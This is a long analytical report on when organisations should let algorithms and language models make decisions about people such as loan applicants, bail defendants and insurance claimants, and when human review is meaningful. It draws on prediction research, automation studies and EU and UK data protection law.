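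This casts doubt on the premise that the facts lie outside the data, and it also suggests that a language model could do some of the noticing and weighing. A traditional formula couldn't take account of the broken leg because nobody had entered it and, even if somebody had, there were too few past cases to give it a weight. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about injuries and cinemas, so it may be able to draw the right conclusion from a single mention.

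Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a system of language models diagnosed at least 80% correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The comparison favoured the system because the physicians were generalists who were not allowed to search the internet or consult colleagues, and the study came from a vendor. Still, it is reasonable evidence that software can make good use of unusual facts once somebody has written them down, though it provides little evidence about facts that nobody has recorded.

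Other evidence suggests that models do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. According to Margondai and colleagues, models can often find the faulty file from a description of a software bug alone, but they do so far more often for code from a well-known test than for other code, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. Models mostly have not memorised a company's own code, customers and habits. In a 2024 study, AI agents had to browse, write code and message colleagues in a simulated software company. The best completed about 30% of 175 tasks.

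Such scores go out of date quickly, and Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that people's advantage has been shrinking from one test to the next. The tests also don't isolate the ability at issue. A better test would give a model and an experienced employee the same files, then measure how much the employee's knowledge from outside the files helped her.

A model's confidence may matter as much as its knowledge. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly rated their confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. An account manager who can't explain a restaurant's late payments may realise this and ring the owner, but if a model produces a confident explanation from incomplete files, nobody has a reason to ring. Companies can guard against this, for example by requiring a call before any customer loses credit, but somebody first has to recognise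 that the files are often incomplete.

People also keep some facts out of the files on purpose. The restaurant's owner might tell the account manager that his business partner is ill and ask her not to write it down. If she knows that software reads her emails, she may leave out other things as well. Other facts aren't in any record until somebody goes and looks. A model can ask questions by email or phone, but visits are harder to automate. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that robots complete only 12% of real household tasks. The informational argument is strongest where the work depends on visits and information shared in confidence, and weakest where a person reviews documents that a model can also read.

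### When the past stops being a guide

A system can miss a change in conditions as well as the facts of a particular case. As Recht explains, anyone who predicts from past frequencies has to assume that the future will be like the past. A new law or a pandemic can break that assumption for thousands of cases at once. People can read about a new law on the day it passes, but a model that learns only from completed cases can't learn its effects until cases under it have been completed.

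Grove and Meehl considered a similar worry, that a formula developed at one clinic might not suit the patients of another. They replied that a formula that is 20% more accurate than clinicians can lose half of that advantage at a new clinic and still be more accurate than they are. Simple formulas that give every factor equal weight also do very well, so the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Clinicians have the same problem, since they learned from particular patients in particular places. An underwriter with thirty years' experience has also learned from past cases, and may adjust as slowly as a model does when conditions change.

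These replies are good where change is gradual but weaker after a sudden break, when the factors that used to matter may not matter at all. Grove and Meehl partly allow for this, because they assume that nobody has a positive reason to think the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones.

Even if systems miss context, it doesn't follow that a person must approve every case. Somebody has to compare predictions with results and be able to suspend the system. Grove and Meehl thought that a trainee or a clerk could do the comparison by counting hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This is slow for loans, because borrowers may take years to default. Staff who handle individual cases may spot problems much sooner, so a lender that removes all of them could lose that early warning. But they could probably still spot problems by reviewing only a sample of cases.

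### What organisations owe people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an early chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966 and was alarmed when users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the same title gives the central distinction as one between deciding, which people can program, and choosing, which is a product of judgement. In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that the limits on their use are ethical, so evidence of their accuracy would not refute his argument.

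However, he added that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. That reason depends on the state of technology, so it would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raises a similar difficulty in his 2019 book. According to the University of Toronto's summary, it contrasts the "reckoning" that AI does with judgement, which he defines as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. In the lecture abstract *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith claims that nothing in AI "as currently conceived" comes close to this kind of judgement. High test scores since then don't prove him wrong, because a system could score well without being committed to anything.

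Pamuk (2023) objects in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* that Smith's conception of judgement is highly idealised and has less clear implications for when to use AI than he suggests. A loan officer on her eightieth application of the day may not meet Smith's standard either. An employer who wants this kind of judgement has to give her time and the authority to disagree with the system.

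Individual justice is a firmer basis for the normative argument because it starts from the person affected, not from the machine's shortcomings. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), describes it as the idea that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals and assessed case by case. This differs from consistency, since a model can treat similar applicants alike without anyone considering any of them individually. The idea has a long history in law, and Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022), argues that courts act against law's commitment to it when they rely on predictions from whole populations.

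Statisticians have long had an answer to the claim that each case is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a version of this claim in 1942, arguing that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to critics of this kind that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with other patients would be useless too. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he will play only once.

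That answers Allport convincingly, but the prisoner is using the odds to make his own choice, whereas a lender uses other people's defaults to decide whether to give an applicant a loan. The applicant can accept that the odds are accurate and still object that nobody listened to her.

Grove and Meehl also admit that it is hard to decide which group to count a person in, and that the odds differ from group to group. An applicant who left work for five years to care for a parent could belong with the long-term unemployed or with carers returning to work. The philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach argue that where society is already unjust, deciding which cases are relevantly alike requires human deliberation. Their argument supports human judgement about the groups, but a committee could make that judgement in advance, which wouldn't by itself give each applicant a hearing.

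If a lender's model had every relevant fact and weighed them all better than any loan officer could, the informational argument for keeping the officer would fail. The applicant's objection would still stand, because she never claimed that the lender had made a mistake. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are sceptical that machines make better decisions about people than humans do, and they argue that algorithms change the nature of decisions.

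Giving every applicant individual consideration may still lead to more wrong refusals. If officers wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 good applicants and the model wrongly refuses eight, having officers decide every case denies loans to four more good applicants per 100. Defenders of individual justice have to argue that consideration justifies these extra errors, or find a way to provide it with fewer of them, such as a hearing for applicants who contest a refusal. In business, the argument applies to hiring, dismissal and credit, but not to decisions about goods, such as how much stock to order.

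Perhaps software could provide the hearing. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one, but the gap could be reduced and perhaps eliminated. That matters to a company worried about complaints, but less to someone who thinks a human hearing is a right, because people can be satisfied with less than they are entitled to.

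Keeping a person in the loop may not satisfy that right either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system, when the central question is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A loan officer who reads every file but never hears from an applicant might satisfy the informational argument, but she would do little for an applicant who wanted somebody to listen.

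## The view that judgement should go where a model does better

If loan officers refuse more good applicants than a model would, each extra refusal harms someone. Some psychologists and economists think this is reason enough to let the model decide. They think a person who reviews its decisions one by one adds expense and may well make the decisions worse.

Meehl made the original case for this view in 1954, when only about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight to chance and to experts having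 received more information than the formula. Grove and four other psychologists published the full meta-analysis in 2000 and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

Nearly half of these comparisons were ties. In *Noise*, an article for managers, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) count ties as wins for the formula because it costs less to run. That is fair if accuracy and cost are all that matter, but it means the case for removing people often rests on lower cost rather than greater accuracy.

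Formulas that beat human judges sometimes still predicted poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers' ratings of prisoners had a correlation of only 0.06 with what happened after release (0 would mean that the ratings were useless, and 1 that they were perfect). A formula based on three facts, including the number of past convictions, reached 0.22, which still left most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

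### Why a fixed rule wins

Recht attributes Meehl's result to how the contest is set up. There are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and only the average score counts. Under these conditions, simple arithmetic shows how much inconsistency worsens that score.

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 70 of them will repay. A rule that predicts repayment for all of them is right 70 times. A loan officer also knows that about 70% repay, so she predicts repayment for 70 and default for 30, choosing between them on hunches unrelated to who will repay. She can expect to be right about 49 of the 70 who repay and nine of the 30 who don't, or 58 in all. She has the same information but does worse than the rule because she treats identical files differently. To beat 70, she needs good information from outside the file.

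Having more information about a case may not help people outperform a model. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a set of experiments from 2020, people predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. They did about as well as statistical tools when they saw only a few facts about each offender, but worse than the tools when they saw more. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for experienced judges.

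Dawes argued for equal weights in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), where "improper" means that the weights are not fitted to past outcomes. Kahneman and colleagues explain how businesses can use this approach. To predict loan defaults, for example, a bank picks six to eight facts that obviously matter, such as assets and liabilities, puts them on a common scale, and adds or subtracts them with equal weight. In many settings this method is about as accurate as a statistical model built from thousands of past loans.

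Recht's conditions also limit where the argument applies. A decision about whether to enter a new market has no short list of outcomes, and a company may face it only once. Kahneman and colleagues concede that algorithms are less useful for decisions that have several dimensions or depend on negotiation.

### A model of the expert

The value of consistency is clearest in judgemental bootstrapping, where a model is built from an expert's judgements and used in her place. The model is built without data on how the cases turned out. In an invented example, a claims adjuster estimates the cost of four injury claims, and a straight line fitted to her estimates gives £90 for each day off work.

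| Days off work | Actual cost | Adjuster's estimate | Model of the adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1,000 | £1,200 | £900 |
| 20 | £2,000 | £1,500 | £1,800 |
| 30 | £3,000 | £2,400 | £2,700 |
| 40 | £4,000 | £3,900 | £3,600 |

The true cost is £100 a day, so the model reproduces her tendency to guess too low. But it removes her inconsistency from case to case, and its average error is £250, compared with her £350. She did better than the model on the last claim, either by luck or because she knew something about the claimant that wasn't in the model. Bootstrapping improves estimates when an expert's departures from her own habits are mostly noise, and worsens them when they mostly reflect facts missing from the model.

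In the comparisons that Dawes collected, experts' departures from a model of their own judgement were mostly noise. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students. A model built to predict the committee's ratings reached 0.25. Dawes also tried models with random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor (higher marks count in favour, for instance). These averaged 0.39, and equal weights reached 0.48. The experts were useful for knowing which factors mattered and in which direction, but their sense of how much each one mattered seems to have made the predictions worse.

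### The underwriter audit

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein measured such inconsistency inside an insurance company for a book also called *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. The company had hired a consulting firm with which two of them were affiliated. The insurer's executives doubted that noise was a serious problem there.

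The executives wrote detailed descriptions of five typical cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the exercise was about disagreement. For pairs of employees who had assessed the same case, the researchers calculated the difference between the two figures as a percentage of their average.

Most of the executives had guessed a difference of 10% or less, such as that between premiums of $9,500 and $10,500. The median difference was 55% between underwriters, equivalent to premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, and 43% between adjusters. One senior executive thought that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Kahneman and colleagues had found similar differences at two other financial firms, averaging 48% and 60% against an expected 5% to 10%. Staff with at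 least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else.

These figures come from consultants who don't name the firms, and they measure disagreement rather than error, because nobody knew the right premium. Still, if two underwriters quote $9,500 and $16,700 for one policy, at least one of them is badly wrong. Everyone in the exercise also worked from the same written file, so a visit to the client can't explain the different quotes.

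An insurer has several ways to reduce such noise without a model. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony recommends, for example, averaging several independent judgements and ranking cases against one another instead of scoring each separately. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against leaving each quote to whichever underwriter is free than for using a model. A language model, unlike a formula, can also give different answers to the same file on different runs, so a company that replaces underwriters with one should audit it in the same way.

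### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

The audit shows that people disagree, but not that a model would decide better. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues studied that question in 2018 using more than half a million bail cases from New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

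Judges released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed a court date. Yet the judges jailed many people with a much lower predicted risk. Mullainathan later gave this pattern as an example of errors that could have been identified in advance.

Judges and models are hard to compare fairly because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges see a defendant's manner in court and hear arguments that are not in the data, so the people they jail may be more dangerous than they appear from their records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

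Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others and cases are assigned to them almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 12 miss court. The model picks ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. All ten were in fact released, so their outcomes are on record and the comparison requires no guesses about jailed defendants. If five of the ten missed court, only ten of the remaining 80 did, so the model has chosen better than the strict judge.

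The model did better than the judges on this kind of test. The researchers' best-known figures come from a simulation of a policy for the whole city. In it, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. The simulation assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, so its figures are less certain than the comparison between judges.

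They also built a model of the judges' own decisions, and it too outperformed the judges, as expected from bootstrapping. Whatever the judges picked up in the courtroom seems, on the whole, to have misled them.

The method can test whether to jail more people than a lenient judge does, but it can show little about people whom every judge jails. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections often fail with selective labels even when the data include everything the experts used. If loan officers always refuse a certain type of applicant, there are no repaid loans of that type to learn from. A lender can create the missing evidence by approving a small random sample of those it would normally refuse and accepting some defaults, but a court could hardly do the same with defendants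 it thinks dangerous. Researchers are still working on the problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes new methods for it and names financial services among the fields where people are bringing AI into decisions.

### Who chose the outcome?

Critics reply that all these comparisons begin after someone has chosen what to predict. In New York, the law had made that choice. In a business, an analyst may make it by picking whichever outcome the database happens to record.

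A bank might train a model to predict whether a firm will default within a year. One of its officers lends to an old customer in a bad year because the firm has kept large deposits at the bank for two decades and probably will again. If the firm defaults, a comparison with the model would count the loan as a mistake, although it may have served the bank's aims. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this difficulty and checked two other aims that judges might have. They found that their model could reduce missed court dates, violent crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. These results address those aims well, but they don't cover a judge who releases a single mother because of what jail would do to her children.

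Even a well-chosen outcome may not settle the decision. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) points out that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to decide bail, which is a judgement about what ought to happen. In its experiments, some people said whether a picture or text had certain factual features, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. Others saw the relevant rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs, and said whether it had been broken. The factual answers implied more violations than the judgements made with the rule in view. A landlord who trained a model on the factual answers would unintentionally get a harsher policy than people who knew the rule would have applied.

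This reply is a strong objection to choosing the predicted outcome carelessly, but it doesn't justify case-by-case review. A bank that cares about deposits can add them to what the model predicts. A loan officer who overrides the model may be serving the bank's wider aims, her own aims, or no aim at all. The bank can find out which only by writing down its aims, and it can then build them into the model.

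### The same mistake every time

Sibony concedes that an algorithm can be systematically biased, perhaps because it learned from biased people, and will then repeat the same mistakes. He thinks companies should correct such algorithms rather than reject them.

*Noise* argues that people's errors don't cancel out in insurance, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money. Suppose the right premium is £10,000, half the underwriters quote £8,000 and half £12,000, and customers accept only the low quotes. For every 100 enquiries, the insurer loses 50 customers and undercharges the other 50 by £2,000 each, or £100,000 in all. A formula that always quotes £9,500 undercharges all 100 by £500 each, or £50,000 in all. But a formula that always quotes £8,500 undercharges them by £150,000 in all, so a consistent formula does better than the underwriters only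 if its error is small.

A consistent error is easier to correct but may be harder to notice. When two underwriters disagree about a policy, somebody may ask why, but a formula always gives the same answer for the same policy, so there is no disagreement to prompt the question.

### What the view leaves to people

Supporters of removal still want people to set the aims. Dawes's favourite illustration concerned the Denver police, who wanted a bullet that would stop suspects more effectively, while local groups feared worse injuries. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and the public's representatives decided how much each factor should count, giving all three equal weight. A formula combined the ratings and weights, so nobody had to judge all the factors together, and it identified a bullet that stopped people better than the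 existing one without injuring them more.

So far this resembles the relocation view, but supporters of removal don't promise that human judgement will become more valuable, or that the loan officer will have any left to exercise. They accept that somebody should monitor the formula, and Kahneman and colleagues would let managers override it in clear-cut cases, such as the broken leg. Unlike supporters of both earlier views, they don't think a person should routinely review each case.

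The contests support that denial only indirectly, because they compared a person alone with a formula alone, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's answer. American sentencing is a closer test. From the late 1980s, federal guidelines limited judges to a narrow range of sentences for each offence and criminal record. According to one study cited in *Noise*, the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% to 11%. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges saw the same recommended range but could depart from it. Three-quarters of the judges preferred the new system, but the gap between harsh and average judges doubled, and the gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants convicted of the same crimes widened.

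Many judges had objected that the guidelines stopped them from considering the individual, and Dawes had heard the same complaint about university admissions. One applicant, rejected without an interview, asked how anyone at the university could know what she was like. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that they wouldn't have learned it from an interview either. His answer rules out the interview as a means of prediction, but it doesn't address her wish to be heard.

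Even before 2005, a judge could depart from the guidelines' range if she could justify it to an appeal court. A company could likewise require its underwriters to use the formula's price unless they give a written reason that can be challenged.

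## The view that the person stays but the judgement goes

On a fourth view, organisations often keep a person in the process because the law requires it or customers like it, but give her no real chance to judge anything, so her oversight is nominal. For example, an underwriter who has to justify every departure from the formula's price may stop departing from it, though she still signs each quote and the insurer still records that a person set the price. The three earlier views differ on where people should exercise judgement, but share the assumption that a person who keeps a place in the process does something there.

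### The ironies of automation

The argument is much older than today's software. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described what automation leaves for the operators of industrial plants to do. An engineer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the engineer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators mostly watch the system, and if it goes wrong they take over or call someone more experienced.

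Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants required operators to keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because an operator needs to understand what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out. Someone who has only been watching must act quickly on very little information, perhaps with skills that have faded.

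Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't retrace its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, her sense of what looks acceptable is a poor standard. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task".

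Not all of this applies to office work. The half-hour limit is for watching a display that hardly changes, whereas a claims reviewer sees a new file every minute or two. The point about logs applies more closely, since approving a claim without taking it in is at least as easy as copying down a number. The impossible task applies only in part, because a reviewer with information the system lacks, like the account manager who had seen the roadworks, can correct it without being better at weighing the same evidence.

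### How a review becomes a signature

Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes what this can lead to at American health insurers, which process more than five billion claims a year. At a large insurer, software may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers study the most complex ones, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records the reviewer's name and the time. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem, and gives no count of the insurers that work this way. But a conscientious reviewer could end up doing so when there are too many recommendations to study each one.

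Suppose an insurer's software recommends whether to pay each of 300 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. One reviewer has six hours to check them all. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes, so she can read only 36. Even if a proper reading always reveals a mistake, about 99 of every 100 files she picks at random will only confirm the software's recommendation. Nobody has told her to be less careful, but she learns from experience that careful reading is nearly always wasted. If the software then improves and the insurer sends her twice as many claims, she will find mistakes even less often and have time to read only half as large a share of the files.

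| | At first | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a day | 300 | 600 |
| Share that are wrong | 1% | 0.5% |
| Wrong recommendations a day | 3 | 3 |
| Time available for each | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Careful readings for each mistake found | 100 | 200 |
| Working days for each mistake found | 2.8 | 5.6 |

As many mistakes reach customers as before, but she now finds them half as often. With 36 seconds for each claim, she might reasonably open the 20 most unusual files and approve the other 580 with one click. She may also read those 20 less critically because of automation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a system's output.

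The record contains 600 decisions, each with a name, a time and an outcome, just as it would if she had read every file. She hardly ever overturns a recommendation. This could mean that the software is good or that nobody is reading the files, though her managers may find it reassuring. To find out which explanation is right, the insurer could ask someone else to decide a sample of the approved claims from scratch.

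Reviewers under this kind of pressure may also pass the checking to another machine. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The contractors were helping to train a model, not reviewing decisions about customers, but a reviewer with 600 claims to get through has a similar temptation.

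### Four things a reviewer may lack

More time would help the claims reviewer, but it might not be enough. A FedScoop article about AI in the American government points out that a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement without the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

Lack of time is the easiest constraint to see. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the Ford School, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). Lack of information is less visible, because a reviewer can't tell what the software left out of the file. She may also lack authority. If she can only refer a doubtful case to a supervisor with a target for speed, that target may well determine the outcome.

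Finally, reviewers need protection when they disagree with the software. Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the insurer, it would want her to override the recommendation. If she does, there is a 40% chance of a mistake recorded under her name alone. If she approves it, the chance of a mistake is 60%, but most people will blame the software. She is safer approving, even though she expects the approval to be wrong. These incentives could lead even a diligent, sceptical reviewer to stop overriding.

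### The moral crumple zone

Approving is safe for the reviewer only as long as the mistakes stay small. After a public disaster, people look for somebody to blame, and her name is on the record. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares someone in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, even though she had little control over the technology.

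One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks.

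In another case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features were disabled when Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

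Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the causes, and the technician who operated the machine had no way of seeing that it had malfunctioned. This suggests that people most readily blame someone who could in principle have noticed the problem, and a reviewer who approves 580 claims with one click is in that position.

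Elish chose these famous accidents because they illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She was also writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Even so, the accidents show why keeping a person involved can suit an organisation even when that person contributes no judgement. The organisation can claim that a human made the decision, and the person is there to answer for it.

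### Oversight as permission

Green (2021) turned this complaint into a case against rules that rely on human oversight. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that an agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that an official will catch its errors. If she doesn't, both the agency and the software vendor can avoid responsibility. A safeguard that doesn't work can therefore do more harm than none, because without it the agency might not have adopted the algorithm.

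Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process and could reject it. A private company has no obvious equivalent to this democratic process, but it could easily adopt the first step by not counting human review as a safeguard until a trial has shown that reviewers catch errors.

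He objects to treating the official's presence as a reason to approve the algorithm. His argument doesn't show that decisions would improve if agencies removed the official and kept the algorithm, since even an inattentive reviewer occasionally catches an error.

The same reassurance helps to sell software. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coin the term in their title, *Humanwashing*, by analogy with "greenwashing". It refers to language that uses a vague human presence to make a system look as good as possible. They trace part of the problem to two meanings of "loop". In control engineering, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, so a person in the loop steers it. In ordinary speech, keeping colleagues in the loop only means sharing information with them, without expecting them to act. A company can therefore lead customers to think that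 a person is steering the system when she is only receiving notifications.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person is helping to train the system or taking part in live decisions. If she takes part in live decisions, they would also ask what effect she has and what evidence there is for it. If she has no evident effect, they call the arrangement probable humanwashing. Their paper is an argument about language, and they have not yet done the surveys and fieldwork that would show how often reviewers intervene. They could also be wrong about a reviewer who changed nothing last month but would stop a disastrous decision next month. Baum and Laux make the same point about a person who watches closely and chooses not to intervene. A company can distinguish her from someone who isn't watching only by testing what she would do with a bad recommendation.

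### What repair would take

Engineers can reasonably answer that these are all faults in the design of the job, which a better design would fix. Bainbridge spent a good part of her paper on remedies. She argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at their speed, even when this is technically less efficient. Somebody who disagrees with a decision could then trace it back to the step they dispute. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because they can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control.

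One way to improve claims review is to give the reviewer fewer, better-chosen files. If the software sent her only the 36 recommendations it was least certain about, and these included half of the day's three mistakes, she would find 1.5 mistakes a day, or one in every 24 readings. That would give her much more reason to pay attention. Mistakes the software was confident about would still get through, so somebody else has to read a random sample of the rest. Baum and Laux propose layers of this kind, in which one person checks individual decisions, another looks for patterns across many, and a third checks that the organisation follows its own rules. They also suggest comparing a reviewer's decisions with independent benchmarks.

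The insurer could also plant a few wrong recommendations and see whether she catches them. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. Airport scanners can avoid this problem by inserting a picture of a weapon into an image of a bag and identifying it to the screener as a test straight afterwards.

Knight argues that an insurer should be able to reconstruct the facts, rules and recommendation as they stood when somebody made the decision. She says most insurers can show that someone looked at a claim but must assume that nothing important has changed since. Knight's employer presumably gains if insurers agree, but the argument is sound. Without the original facts, a record of who reviewed the claim and when can't show whether the reviewer approved a bad recommendation or a good one that later looked bad.

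Reading all 600 files properly would take 100 hours of work a day, so the insurer would need about 17 reviewers instead of one, which may cost more than the software saves. The cheaper repair is to read 36 files carefully and let the software decide the other 564, with people checking samples. This is probably better than batch approval, but the insurer would have to admit that the software makes most of the decisions. And more time won't give a reviewer anything to contribute if she has no facts of her own and weighs the evidence less well than the software does.

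### How the law distinguishes the two

Organisations have a legal reason not to make that admission. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing an online credit application. These decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company can therefore try to avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer to the process.

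The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in 2017, when they wrote that human involvement has to be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Their guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court considered where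 the outcome was settled in practice, which in this report's terms may be the stage of analysis rather than the stage of choice. It didn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on the score, so a lender whose officers depart from the score in one case out of ten can't be sure whether the ruling applies.

The Dutch data protection authority has applied the same approach to work. In August 2026 it announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. Under the regulator's test, as reported in Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, human review must be effective and capable of changing the outcome. Uber has since changed its practices and has appealed, so the decision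 isn't final. The case was fairly easy because the regulator found no meaningful human involvement at all. The test would be harder to apply to a firm whose reviewers spent 36 seconds on each driver.

Even where Article 22 permits an automated decision under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. This kind of review may be more useful than routine approval, because the reviewer sees fewer cases and each comes with an objection, and perhaps with facts the software never had. But it only helps people who know they can object. In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the position of those affected by ruling that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret.

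Britain now relies more on review after a decision is made. Since February 2026, its law has allowed most significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) says the safeguards include information about the decision and a way to obtain human review, and warns that Uber's process might still have been unlawful in Britain.

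The EU may change Article 22. The European Commission has tried to move away from the view that it is a general prohibition, and the Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR and related laws (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so Article 22 still applies in its current form.

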